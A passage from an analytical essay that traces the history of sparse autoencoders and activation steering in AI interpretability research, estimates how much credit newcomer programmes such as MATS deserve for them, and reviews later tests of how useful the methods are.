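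Their results on a real language model were much weaker. They trained a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters on Wikipedia and applied autoencoders to its activations. Nobody knows the true features of such a model, so they used indirect signs of success that had worked on the artificial data. One sign was that dictionaries of different sizes shared many features, which would be unlikely unless they had found the true ones. On the real model, the dictionaries' features often didn't match.

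Dictionary entries that never became active were another sign. On the artificial data, they had meant that the dictionary had more entries than there were features to find. None appeared this time, even in the largest dictionaries. Taken literally, this suggested that the model had more than 100,000 features in a 256-dimensional space. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge called this "very weak, tentative evidence", but pointed out that, if it were true, extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training the models, which would make building models without superposition increasingly attractive.

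In a later comment, Sharkey said he regretted publishing the figure because many readers had taken it too seriously. He wrote that the autoencoders for the language model had probably been trained too little. He also admitted that he had mistakenly divided the L1 penalty in the loss by the dictionary size, which weakened the penalty for large dictionaries and made a good setting harder to find. As he remembered it, Logan Riggs noticed the problem while working on the paper with Cunningham.

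On 30 April 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge posted a short set of slides with new results from a tiny language model. The results looked more promising and supported the view that the earlier autoencoders had been undertrained. The three described the update as small and scrappy, and said they had had little time for the project since December. By June, all three had left Conjecture.

Others had started to repeat the work. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so a group preparing for MATS reimplemented the experiment on artificial data, got similar results and published its own code at the start of June. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had also replicated it, as had Adam Shai. A replication on small transformers followed two weeks later. By July, posts on LessWrong tentatively claimed more than 600 features with a single meaning in a small language model. They also reported that sparse coding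 found more interpretable features than the alternatives did, as scored by another language model.

### Two papers in three weeks

The newcomers' paper appeared on 15 September 2023. Hoagy Cunningham listed his affiliations as MATS and EleutherAI, an open research group. Aidan Ewart listed EleutherAI and the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Logan Riggs listed EleutherAI, and the fourth author, Robert Huben, listed none. Sharkey, by then at Apollo Research, supervised the project, and MATS counts only Cunningham as a fellow on it.

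Cunningham and colleagues studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They mostly took activations from the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. They had thousands of features to judge, too many to read by hand, so they used an automatic method from OpenAI. GPT-4 reads passages where a feature is active and writes a description of it. A language model then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

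GPT-4's descriptions of the first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57. A feature for words beginning with "w" did well, and one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" did worst. Cunningham and colleagues also compared sparse autoencoders with other ways of choosing directions, including single dimensions of the residual stream, random directions and two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. With 150 features from each method, sparse autoencoders scored much higher in the early layers, but they were about level with independent component analysis in layer 4 and brought very little improvement in the final layer. Cunningham and colleagues thought the scoring might be partly responsible, because later features are often best explained by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 didn't see.

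They also tested whether the features affected what the model did. The model had to complete sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the answer is "Bob". They ran it again with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", recorded the features, and copied a few of them at a time into the original run. This moved the model's predictions towards "Vanessa" with fewer and smaller changes than editing principal components did. A dictionary trained without the L1 penalty did not have this advantage, so sparsity contributed to it. Sparser dictionaries also reconstructed the activations less accurately, which limited how close the edited predictions could get to those from the "Vanessa" run.

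In one case study, a feature was active on certain apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the probability the model gave to "s" coming next, as one would expect of a feature that helps write "let's". This is clear evidence about one feature, but the researchers had searched for good examples.

Nineteen days later, on 4 October, Anthropic published Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*|.

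All its authors worked there, and its first author, Trenton Bricken, had commented on a draft of the interim report and replicated its experiment.

Anthropic had spent the intervening year on all three of the approaches in *Toy Models*. Bricken and colleagues gave up on building models without superposition because they found that neurons could remain polysemantic even without it. In their example, a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common features each predict a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features. Ten months earlier, Sharkey,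 Braun and Millidge had found the idea of building models without superposition increasingly attractive.

Anthropic had also found that standard dictionary learning methods overfit. Bricken and colleagues chose the sparse autoencoder partly because it could handle very large datasets. They also worried that stronger methods might find features the model itself couldn't access, whereas an autoencoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own layers. They described their method as similar to Sharkey's and mentioned interim reports that had "independently investigated the sparse autoencoder approach in response to Toy Models", leading up to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. The groups worked independently but were in contact, which makes it harder to assign credit.

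Anthropic's experiment used a smaller model and far more data. Bricken and colleagues studied 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, compared with about 7 million for the dictionaries in Cunningham's "Alice and Bob" experiment. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features, and most of their detailed analysis was of one with 4,096. When features stopped responding to anything, the researchers reset them to match data that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly.

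They argued that several of the features were specific, causally affected the model's output and did not correspond to any neuron. They also argued that the typical feature was interpretable, and that together the features explained a significant part of what the layer did. They looked for a single number that would show whether an autoencoder was working, but found none satisfactory. They judged subjectively that more data made the features "sharper". The evidence was much more extensive than in the earlier work, though it came from a one-layer model.

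### Steering before 2023

Activation steering has a separate history that starts with vector arithmetic. In a famous example from word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". By 2016, researchers working on image generators could add a smile to a face by moving along a suitable direction.

The term "steering vector" comes from *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022). Nishant Subramani and Matthew Peters worked at the Allen Institute for AI, and Nivedita Suresh at Arrive Bio. They asked whether adding one vector to the activations of an unchanged language model could make it produce any sentence they chose. They used the smallest GPT-2, whose activation vectors have 768 numbers. For each target sentence, they started with a random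 vector and adjusted it to make the model as likely as possible to write that sentence.

When they added the vector in the middle of the network, at layer 6 or 7 of 12, the score for matching the target sentence was between 99 and 100 out of 100. The score was only 34 when they added it at the input, and 7 when they added it just before the output. These results show that such vectors exist, but a vector for one exact sentence is not much use for controlling a model's behaviour in general.

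Subramani and colleagues then took a step towards that. They found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant and business reviews, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the difference to the vector for a new sentence could reverse its sentiment. Multiplying the difference by 1.5 turned "The desserts were very bland" into "the desserts were very tasty". From positive to negative, the same multiplier turned "the taste is excellent!" into a repetitive string about bitter taste, while a multiplier of 2 gave "the taste is unpleasant." The method did about as well as several systems built for the task, but worse than the best ones, and it still needed a separate optimisation for every sentence.

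### "Love" minus "Hate"

In early 2023, Alexander Turner, Ulisse Mini and others found a way to avoid the optimisation while studying a small network trained to find cheese in a maze. They took the difference between its activations on the same maze with and without the cheese. When they subtracted this "cheese vector" from its activations as it ran, the network largely ignored the cheese.

They tried the same approach on a language model and posted the results on LessWrong in May. The paper, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), followed on 20 August. MATS lists three of its seven authors as fellows: Lisa Thiergart, David Udell and Mini. Turner mentored them.

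The method, called activation addition, needs only two short prompts, one with the desired property and one with its opposite. The researcher runs the model on each, records the activations at a chosen layer, and subtracts. While the model is processing a user's prompt, the researcher adds a multiple of this difference at the same layer:

**h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)**

Here h is the activation on the user's prompt, h₊ and h₋ are the activations on the two contrasting prompts, and c sets the strength. If the contrasting prompts differ in length, the researcher pads the shorter one to match. The model's weights don't change.

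As an invented example, suppose an activation vector had only two entries, and that "Love" produced (0.9, 0.4) and "Hate" produced (−0.5, 0.4). The difference is (1.4, 0). Whatever the two prompts have in common, such as being a single English word about a feeling, cancels out. With c = 2, steering adds (2.8, 0) to the model's activation on the user's prompt, changing it from, say, (−1.1, 0.7) to (1.7, 0.7).

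Turner and colleagues give the example of the prompt "I hate you because", which the unmodified model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen." With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

An example like this could be luck, so they also ran larger tests. Most used GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and activation vectors of 1,600 numbers. They made a wedding vector by subtracting the activations for a blank space from those for "weddings". On a sample of 300,000 web documents, half of them about weddings, adding the vector made the model better at predicting sentences about weddings and kept it about as good at predicting other sentences. When the model generated text, more than 90% of its completions mentioned weddings with the vector added at the best layer, compared with about 2% without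 it. Vectors for other single-word topics had weaker effects, raising the share of relevant completions by 5 to 20 percentage points, except for "art", where the method failed.

A revised version from October 2024 includes tests on newer models. On prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, steering lowered the average toxicity score of Meta's open model OPT from 0.134 to 0.112, but also made its text less fluent. The score for LLaMA-3, a more recent Meta model, fell only from 0.114 to 0.108.

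### Parallel work and averaging

In June 2023, after Turner and colleagues' forum post but before their paper, Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard published inference-time intervention, a method for making a model's answers more truthful. They trained simple classifiers to find which attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words) had different activations for true and false statements. They then shifted those heads' activations in the direction from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. Turner and colleagues describe Li's method as similar to theirs and independently developed. One of Li's co-authors, Martin Wattenberg, had also worked on *Toy Models of Superposition*.

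In October, Andy Zou and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere published a paper on representation engineering, a broader set of techniques for finding and changing a model's representations of concepts such as honesty and emotion. Turner and colleagues say this work followed theirs.

Activation addition takes its vector from a single pair of prompts, so the vector also picks up accidental differences between them. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, including Turner, reduced this problem in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) by averaging over many pairs. Some later papers, including *Angular Steering* (2025), cite this work under Nina Panickssery's other surname, Rimsky.

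Each pair consisted of the same multiple-choice question with two different answers. One answer showed the behaviour of interest and the other showed its opposite. In one question, the developers say they would like to make the model speak more informally and ask whether it consents. "Yes" counts as corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction, and "no" as the opposite. The steering vector is the average difference in activations at the answer letter:

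**v = (1/N) Σ (a₊ − a₋)**

If the accidental differences are independent from pair to pair, averaging over N pairs shrinks them by a factor of √N, so 400 pairs leave a twentieth of the noise in a single pair. Averaging doesn't remove a difference that all the pairs share, so if the desired answer were always "A", the vector would partly represent choosing "A".

Panickssery and colleagues made vectors for seven behaviours, including hallucination, refusal and sycophancy, which is telling users what they seem to want to hear. They tested the vectors on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, adding the vector at every position after the user's prompt. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the smaller model's reply with the sycophancy vector added called it "a great idea". With the vector subtracted, the reply politely explained why the diet was unhealthy.

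On 50 new multiple-choice questions per behaviour, most of the effects in the larger model were substantial. Adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability the model gave to the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Instructing the model to be corrigible, without the vector, gave 0.79, and combining the instruction with the added vector gave 0.93. Sycophancy was an exception, as adding its vector slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60.

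The method also needed little compute. Making a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. Steering a fine-tuned model changed its behaviour further in both directions for three of the seven behaviours. Steered models did about as well as unsteered ones on a test of general knowledge, but large multipliers made their writing noticeably worse. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) later extended the method to the 70-billion-parameter version.

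Subramani's group averaged steering vectors in 2022, and Li's group averaged activations in June 2023. In December 2023, Panickssery and colleagues added a simple method for applying averaging to a wide range of behaviours in a modern chat model.

### Who published what

The table lists both histories in chronological order. The affiliations for activation addition and contrastive activation addition come from the papers' 2024 revisions, so some of the researchers may have worked elsewhere when the first versions appeared.

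| Date | Who | Where they worked | What they published |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Yun and colleagues | Facebook AI Research, Berkeley, New York University | Dictionary learning on BERT |
| May 2022 | Subramani and colleagues | Allen Institute for AI, Arrive Bio | Steering vectors found by optimisation |
| September 2022 | Elhage and colleagues | Anthropic, Harvard | Toy models of superposition |
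| December 2022 | Sharkey, Braun and Millidge | Conjecture | Sparse autoencoders on artificial data and a small language model |
| Early 2023 | Turner, Mini and others | Turner's research group | The "cheese vector" in a maze-solving network |
| April 2023 | Sharkey, Braun and Millidge | All had left Conjecture by June | Update on a minuscule language model |
| June 2023 | A group preparing for MATS | No shared institution | Replication of the interim report, with public code |
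| June 2023 | Li and colleagues | Harvard | Inference-time intervention |
| August 2023 (forum post in May) | Turner and colleagues | Independent, MATS, MIRI, University of Bristol, Arb Research, Anthropic | Activation addition |
| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | EleutherAI, MATS, Bristol AI Safety Centre, Apollo Research | Sparse autoencoders on Pythia models |
| October 2023 | Zou and colleagues | Center for AI Safety, Carnegie Mellon and others | Representation engineering |
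| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | Anthropic | Sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer |
| December 2023 | Panickssery and colleagues | Anthropic, Harvard, University of Göttingen, Center for Human-Compatible AI | Contrastive activation addition |

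## How much of the credit belongs to newcomer projects

Estimating k, the newcomers' counterfactual share of a hit's value, requires knowing who did the work, whether a programme caused them to do it, and how soon somebody else would have done it. All three matter because a beginner might write an important paper that she would have written without any programme, or a programme might cause a paper whose main result a laboratory publishes a month later.

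### Who counts as a newcomer

Few of the people who developed the two methods were newcomers in the ordinary sense. Sharkey's group and Anthropic's researchers were company employees, and Turner had a doctorate and was mentoring the MATS fellows among his co-authors.

The paper by Cunningham and colleagues best fits the label of newcomer project. Cunningham was a MATS fellow, and grants from two charitable funders supported Riggs and Huben. But Sharkey, who had already published the method, supervised them, and they name his report as the motivation for their work.

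Some MATS fellows were also new to the field but not to research. According to MATS, 10% of the fellows in its winter 2023–24 program already had a PhD, and another 17% had a master's as their highest qualification.

If newcomers must have led the work for it to count as a newcomer hit, only the public replications of June 2023 and Cunningham's paper count for sparse autoencoders, and all of these followed the interim report. For steering, there may be nothing to count, because Turner led the project. A looser definition includes any work from the open community, meaning people outside the big laboratories who posted their results publicly as they went. Sharkey's and Turner's groups both qualify under that definition, so the community can claim a large part in both methods.

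Supporters of the hits-based case can choose either reading, but they have to use the same one for the benefits and the costs. Crediting newcomers with everything the open community produced while counting only the beginners' stipends makes the case look much better than it should. Under the loose reading, the costs include Conjecture's salaries and Turner's own time, which cost far more than a weekend hackathon. And if the hits came from experienced people publishing rough results early, a funder should pay more of them to do that, not necessarily run more projects for beginners.

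### Did the programmes cause the work?

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 respondents named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor and 13 one-to-one support from staff. MATS concluded that connections and credentials dominated, although skills were the most common single answer.

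How much credit the programme deserves depends partly on whether it improved participants' research skills or only their résumés. Someone who has learned to do better research can add to what the field produces. A stronger résumé may also lead to more research, but it may only change which of two capable people gets a job.

MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. It also describes alumni's answers about how it helped them as subjective. Respondents can't observe what they would have done without the programme, and people who are grateful for an opportunity or whose reputation is tied to it may overestimate its effect.

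The survey is especially weak evidence about the two famous methods, activation addition and sparse autoencoders. MATS's breakdown by cohort starts with the summer of 2023 and covers 106 people, only ten of whom last attended that summer. The other 96 attended later, after the first papers on both methods had appeared.

MATS also asked its winter 2023–24 scholars what they might have done instead of the programme, and allowed more than one answer. About 24% said they might have done alignment research on their own without a mentor, and 21% said they might have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment. So for roughly a quarter of scholars, the programme may have improved research that they would have attempted anyway.

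Nanda described the improvement in a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*. He said the founders of MATS had noticed many talented people who wanted to do alignment research and many researchers who would mentor them "if someone made them", but that this wasn't happening on its own. He was mentoring nine people at the time and thought his guidance added significant value, though he also said many of his scholars were very competent and worked mostly by themselves.

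Cunningham's own history is mixed evidence. According to the paper's acknowledgements, MATS greatly helped him, but he and his collaborators had started replicating the interim report before the programme began. They might have carried on without it, or they might have started early only because they were about to join.

Comparing applicants who narrowly got into MATS with those who narrowly missed would give better evidence, as well as testing selection as already suggested. For the summer 2026 programme, MATS received about 2,200 applications, made about 120 offers and put lower-ranked applicants on waiting lists. If the people at the top of those lists went on to publish much less than the last people to receive offers, this would suggest the programme caused the difference, although some people on the waiting lists may later get a place or find a mentor elsewhere.

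MATS already has part of the data. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* draws on a tracker with 584 entries, which records each fellow's paper and citation counts. The tracker covers only fellows, so it cannot show what similar people achieved without the programme.

### Discoveries that several people make

Even if MATS did cause Cunningham's paper, the field would have lost little without it if another group had been about to publish the same thing. Historians and sociologists call a discovery that several people make independently a "multiple". Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at evolution by natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone at almost the same time. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* recounts that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed nearly 150 such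 cases by 1922.

The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961). According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he argued that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", and that the discoveries only one person made are the ones that need special explanation. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left unpublished many discoveries that other scientists later made independently. This is unusually good evidence because it shows what happened without the first discoverer's contribution.

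Two years later, Merton (1963) pointed out that inventors, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists, among others, had repeatedly noticed multiples over the previous century and a half.

A list of examples cannot show how common multiples are. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to measure this across more than 40 million journal articles. They treated papers as equivalent discoveries if they had independently displaced the same older paper, meaning that later researchers cited the new paper instead of the old one. This measures whether papers played the same role in later work, which they can do without containing the same idea.

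Li and colleagues concluded that breakthroughs do tend to be made independently by more than one person, and that historical context explains them better than individual genius. But they also found a long tail of discoveries with far more independent discoverers than a Poisson model predicts. In that model, if an average of μ other people would make a discovery, the chance that nobody else does is e^(−μ), or 37% when μ is 1. The long tail means that one average doesn't describe every discovery, so the general pattern is a poor guide to any particular method.

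Conditions in interpretability made it more likely that several groups would independently reach the same solution. On The Inside View, Nanda called superposition probably the field's biggest frontier, and *Toy Models of Superposition* had already proposed dictionary learning as one way to address it. But he also put the whole field at only 30 to 50 people, which limits how many could have been working on any one solution.

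### Credit as time saved

Suppose that a method is useful for T months, that it is equally valuable in each of them, and that a better method then replaces it on a date that doesn't depend on when the first one appeared. If the newcomers brought it forward by Δ months, then

**k ≈ Δ / T**

A method that arrives 3 months early and stays useful for 36 gives k = 3/36, or about 8%.

The value of k depends heavily on the assumption that every month is equally valuable. The method's value might instead grow steadily from zero as more people use it. If a 3-month delay pushes back all of that growth, the field loses the last 3 months, which are the most valuable, and k is 1 − (33/36)², or about 16%. If the field catches up as soon as the method appears, it loses only the first 3 months, when hardly anyone would have been using the method, and k is (3/36)², or 0.7%.

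There may also be some chance, q, that nobody else would have found the method while it was still useful. Then

**k ≈ q + (1 − q) × Δ / T**

If q, the chance that the method would never have appeared, is 10%, the credit in the example rises from 8% to 17.5%. A fairly small q can therefore add more to the credit than the expected delay does.

Credit calculated this way for each group separately doesn't sum to the credit for the groups together. Suppose three groups would publish the same method in January, in February and in the following January. Removing the first group delays the method by a month, removing only the second causes no delay, and removing both delays it by a year. Judging each newcomer project separately could therefore make all of them look unnecessary. The hits-based case is about newcomer research as a whole, so the right calculation removes all the newcomers at once.

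### Sparse autoencoders

Anthropic researchers were already training autoencoders for this purpose when the interim report came out. Bricken and colleagues say that Trenton Bricken first implemented sparse autoencoders there and pushed for their use, and they mention early experiments on toy problems and small image models. They also credit Sharkey's group for concentrating on the method, which Anthropic had been exploring as one of several.

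Huben, one of Cunningham's co-authors, compared the two projects three days after Anthropic published. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, he wrote that both teams had followed the interim report, though he didn't know how directly it had inspired Anthropic.

Sharkey seems to be the only person involved who has given a number. In a later comment on *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, he guessed that the report had brought this line of research forward by "somewhere between 0.1 to 4 counterfactual months", which he called a win. If sparse autoencoders stay useful for three years, his guess implies a k between 0.3% and 11%. Sharkey has an interest in the answer, but his estimate is modest, and its fortyfold range suggests the question is hard even for someone who was there.

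His estimate also applies only on the loose reading, because he and his co-authors worked at a company. On the strict reading, the interim report would still have appeared without the newcomers, and Anthropic's paper presumably would have too. If the whole gain were the 19 days between Cunningham's paper and Anthropic's, k would be 1.7% over three years.

### Activation steering

Steering is harder to judge because the other groups' methods were less similar. If Li's inference-time intervention, which appeared independently, would have served the same purpose, the speed-up from Turner's method was about a month. But Li's method needed trained classifiers, while Turner's needed only two short prompts. Much of the appeal of Turner's method was that almost anyone could try it, so Li's may not have had the same effect.

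The next candidate is representation engineering, which Zou's group published about five months after Turner's forum post. Without Turner's work, it might have appeared later, or on the same day it did.

Subramani's group had already added and subtracted steering vectors in 2022. Somebody could have simplified that approach at any time, but a year passed before Turner's group published a version without the optimisation. This is some evidence that the next step was less obvious than it looks now, and it makes a one-year delay believable.

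The table gives k for different assumptions about both methods. The figures use the simple formula and leave out any chance that nobody else would have found the method.

| Assumption | Months saved | Useful for 2 years | Useful for 3 years | Useful for 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders, Sharkey's low estimate | 0.1 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoders, gap between the two 2023 papers | 0.6 | 2.6% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
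| Sparse autoencoders, Sharkey's high estimate | 4 | 17% | 11% | 7% |
| Steering, if Li's method would have replaced it | 1 | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Steering, if Zou's methods would have replaced it | 5 | 21% | 14% | 8% |
| Either method, a year's delay | 12 | 50% | 33% | 20% |

The gap between publication dates is an unreliable measure of time saved. It is shorter than the time saved if the second group learned from the first, and longer if the second group already had its results and was still writing them up.

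Most of the figures are far below the 50% in the invented example at the start, where each hit had to be worth 5,000 researcher-weeks. At a k of 8%, each hit would have to be worth about 30,000 researcher-weeks, and at 2%, 125,000, or about 2,400 years of one person's work. If Turner's project doesn't count as a newcomer project, the example has only one hit left instead of two, and the required value doubles.

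### What the newcomers added

Supporters can reply that counting only the time saved between publications misses much of what the newcomers did. They may have helped the laboratories move faster. Bricken and colleagues thank Cunningham, Riggs, Huben and Ewart for detailed comments, discuss their interim results at length, and cite their paper as a sign that the method could work on somewhat larger models. Anthropic considered scaling up the method to be one of the most important next questions, so early evidence that it was possible may have been useful. But Bricken and colleagues add that they had similar preliminary results of their own, and they don't say that the outside work changed their plans or pace.

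There are also signs that Anthropic mainly needed engineering next. Bricken and colleagues expected much of the field's progress to depend on a difficult scaling problem, of a kind large AI laboratories know how to handle. When Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to one of its commercial models in 2024, a member of the open team wrote in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* that the design seemed almost identical to what both teams had used eight months earlier. If so, neither team's original design explains the difference between a small demonstration and a large one.

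Public code was probably more useful to researchers outside the laboratories. Cunningham's group published theirs, and a single training run took less than an hour on one graphics processor. But Nanda soon provided an alternative here too. He replicated Anthropic's results on an open model and released two trained autoencoders, a tutorial and some rough training code. Anthropic's paper announced the release. He was no longer a newcomer by then, so on the strict reading his release would have appeared anyway.

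A second discovery is also useful as a check on the first. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, Huben called the overlap a form of replication, and the two projects tested the method on different parts of very different models. Excluding the parameters that convert words to and from vectors, Huben estimated that Anthropic's model had about 200,000 parameters, compared with 19 million and 300 million for the two his team used. Riggs also got the method to work on the output of attention layers. Because the method worked in all these settings, its success is less likely to be an accident of one model.

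The check has limits because both teams used the same kind of autoencoder with an L1 penalty, which tends to make features look less active than they are. Agreement between the teams couldn't reveal that error. Cunningham and colleagues did report one result that should have made everyone cautious. The autoencoder's copy of the activations in one layer of their smaller model had lost a good deal of information the model needed. When they replaced the original activations with the copy, the model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next word, rose from 25 to 40.

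Newcomers may also deserve credit for extending methods they didn't invent, since they usually took a published idea and tried it somewhere else. Suppose, as an invented example, that extensions to new models and tasks account for 20% of a method's value and would have come a year later without newcomers. If the method is useful for three years, this adds 0.2 × 12/36, or 6.7%, to k. That is about four times the share they get from the 19-day lead on sparse autoencoders. A real estimate would require a list of the extensions and a judgement about which ones a laboratory or university group would have made anyway, and nobody seems to have attempted one.

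Some of the newcomers then joined the laboratories. In *Dictionary Learning Optimization Techniques*, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues describe how Anthropic trains its sparse autoencoders and offer the setup as a starting point for outside groups. If Cunningham's earlier project prepared him for this work, that preparation is a real return on the project. It belongs in t, the value of training and small findings, and including it in k as well would count it twice.

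## Whether a widely adopted method is a useful one

In the test, V measures how much better a method does a job than the alternatives. Uptake only multiplies that advantage, or the loss if the method is worse. Supporters of the hits-based case count sparse autoencoders and activation steering as hits because so many researchers took them up, but uptake doesn't show whether a method is better than the alternatives.

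Suppose 300 researchers use a new method to check whether a model represents some concept. Each check takes ten days, but a plain classifier would give the same answer in eight. Many conference papers would feature the method, and every use of it would waste two days. Now suppose three people use another method once, in a safety test, and find a dangerous behaviour that all the other tests missed. Hardly anybody would cite that method, but it could easily be more useful than the popular one.

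A method's value also depends on what it is used for. Researchers might use a method to learn how a model adds two numbers without making any model safer, or to make a safety test more accurate even though nobody understands why the method works.

Researchers can have good reason to adopt a method before anyone has shown that it is useful. If it has a 10% chance of transforming the field, trying it is a sensible bet, by the same reasoning as hits-based giving. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, described the enthusiasm for SAEs in roughly these terms. They thought the best justification for the field's large investment had been the hope that SAEs would transform everything else researchers wanted to do. Much of the uptake in 2023 and 2024 therefore reflected what people hoped for, and the tests came later.

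### Sparse autoencoders as detectors

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against, so for a long time researchers mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations and how few features they used. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose probing as a test that would be harder to fake. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from a model's activations. If each SAE feature stands for one concept, a probe built from a few features should need fewer examples and be less easily misled by chance patterns in the data.

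They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a headline ran on the front page. Most of their results come from Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. For each SAE probe, they ranked the features by how much their average activation differed between the "yes" and "no" examples, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to those. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the original activations, including ordinary logistic regression and a small neural network.

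Anyone who tries enough SAEs on enough datasets will find some that beat other methods by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked whether a practitioner would be better off with SAE probes available. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on fresh test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. The score was AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

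With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the selection procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having the option slightly lowered the average score. This was no great surprise, since a probe with plenty of good data doesn't need much help. The researchers then made the tasks harder in four ways:

- They cut the training data, to as few as two examples.
- They made one class rare, down to 5% of the examples.
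- They flipped up to half of the training labels at random.
- They tested the probes on data that differed from the training data, for instance by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement on average when data were scarce or unbalanced. In the other two settings, noisy labels and altered data, the validation data would have been misleading, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe was no better with noisy labels and often generalised worse to the altered data.

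One of the altered tasks, in which the probe had to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence, suggests part of the reason. Of the eight features the probe used, one responded to mentions of living rooms and another to objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC by 0.024, so some of the others had been making the probe perform worse.

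These researchers, including Nanda, wrote in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that they "really wanted SAEs to win", and that promising early results kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. MATS, which supported Cunningham's paper, also lists the study among its research, so it can claim some credit for one of the most careful tests of the method. A supporter of breadth can fairly count that test as a benefit, although its results lower the value of the hit.

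Smith and colleagues tested SAEs on detecting harmful user requests, a task more directly useful for safety. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some containing jailbreaks, which are text designed to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks not seen in training. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

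An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new prompts. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 features could, and it did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's copy of the activations instead of the originals. That probe did significantly worse on the new prompts too, which suggests the copy had lost information about harmful intent.

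They left two explanations open. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE was working as it should and the linear probe had found a useful mixture of many concepts. Or the model may have the concept, and the SAE failed to learn it. In either case, a developer who wants to catch harmful requests should use the linear probe.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs. The team had learned from SAE features that harmful and harmless prompts in the training data differed in formatting, for instance in whether they ended with a bracket. The team removed these differences, which may have kept the linear probe from relying on them. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could expose flaws of this kind about as well.

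Google DeepMind's team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own results alone would not have justified this decision, and that no single negative result should change anyone's mind very much. They were concerned that researchers had so rarely found a convincing task on which SAEs beat the alternatives. They speculated that the field was over-invested in SAEs, but they kept SAEs as a tool and thought further work on the method's flaws would be valuable.

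### Both methods against a prompt

Another negative result they cited came from *AxBench*, a Stanford paper in which Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs and steering vectors with prompting and fine-tuning, the ordinary ways of controlling a model. They took 500 concepts from a public list of SAE features and generated 144 training examples for each. They then tested how well each method could make Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in answers to unrelated instructions.

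A language model gave each answer three grades of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which gives low grades more weight than an ordinary average does. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any grade makes the overall score zero. Wu and colleagues also used AUC to measure how well most of the methods could detect the concept in a text.

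| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
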